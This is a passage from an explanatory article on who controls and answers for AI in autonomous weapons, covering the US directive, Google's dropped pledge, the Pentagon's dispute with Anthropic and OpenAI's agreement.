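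*Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, takes the directive to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, and to intervene and override it when necessary. It says that they remain accountable, along with those who design or approve the system. That is a generous reading, since the directive also provides for weapons that operate without supervision. Because the directive is only a policy, the department can rewrite it, and a victim's family cannot sue under it.

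Some companies that supply the software have tried to set their own limits, but these have not always lasted. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not reject the weapons in principle.

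The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic went to court. In early rulings, a federal judge in California suspended the government's measures in March 2026, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related one.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. The terms OpenAI published barred the Pentagon from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. But Horowitz points out that US policy does not generally require a person to approve each attack. The limit is therefore only as strict as the policy, which the Pentagon itself writes.

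The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use lawful tools. The argument has merit because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A company's warning can still affect who is accountable for a death. If a developer tells a defence ministry in writing that its model is too unreliable to choose targets, and the ministry uses it to choose them anyway, the officials who approved that use cannot later say that the first mistaken strike on civilians was unforeseeable.
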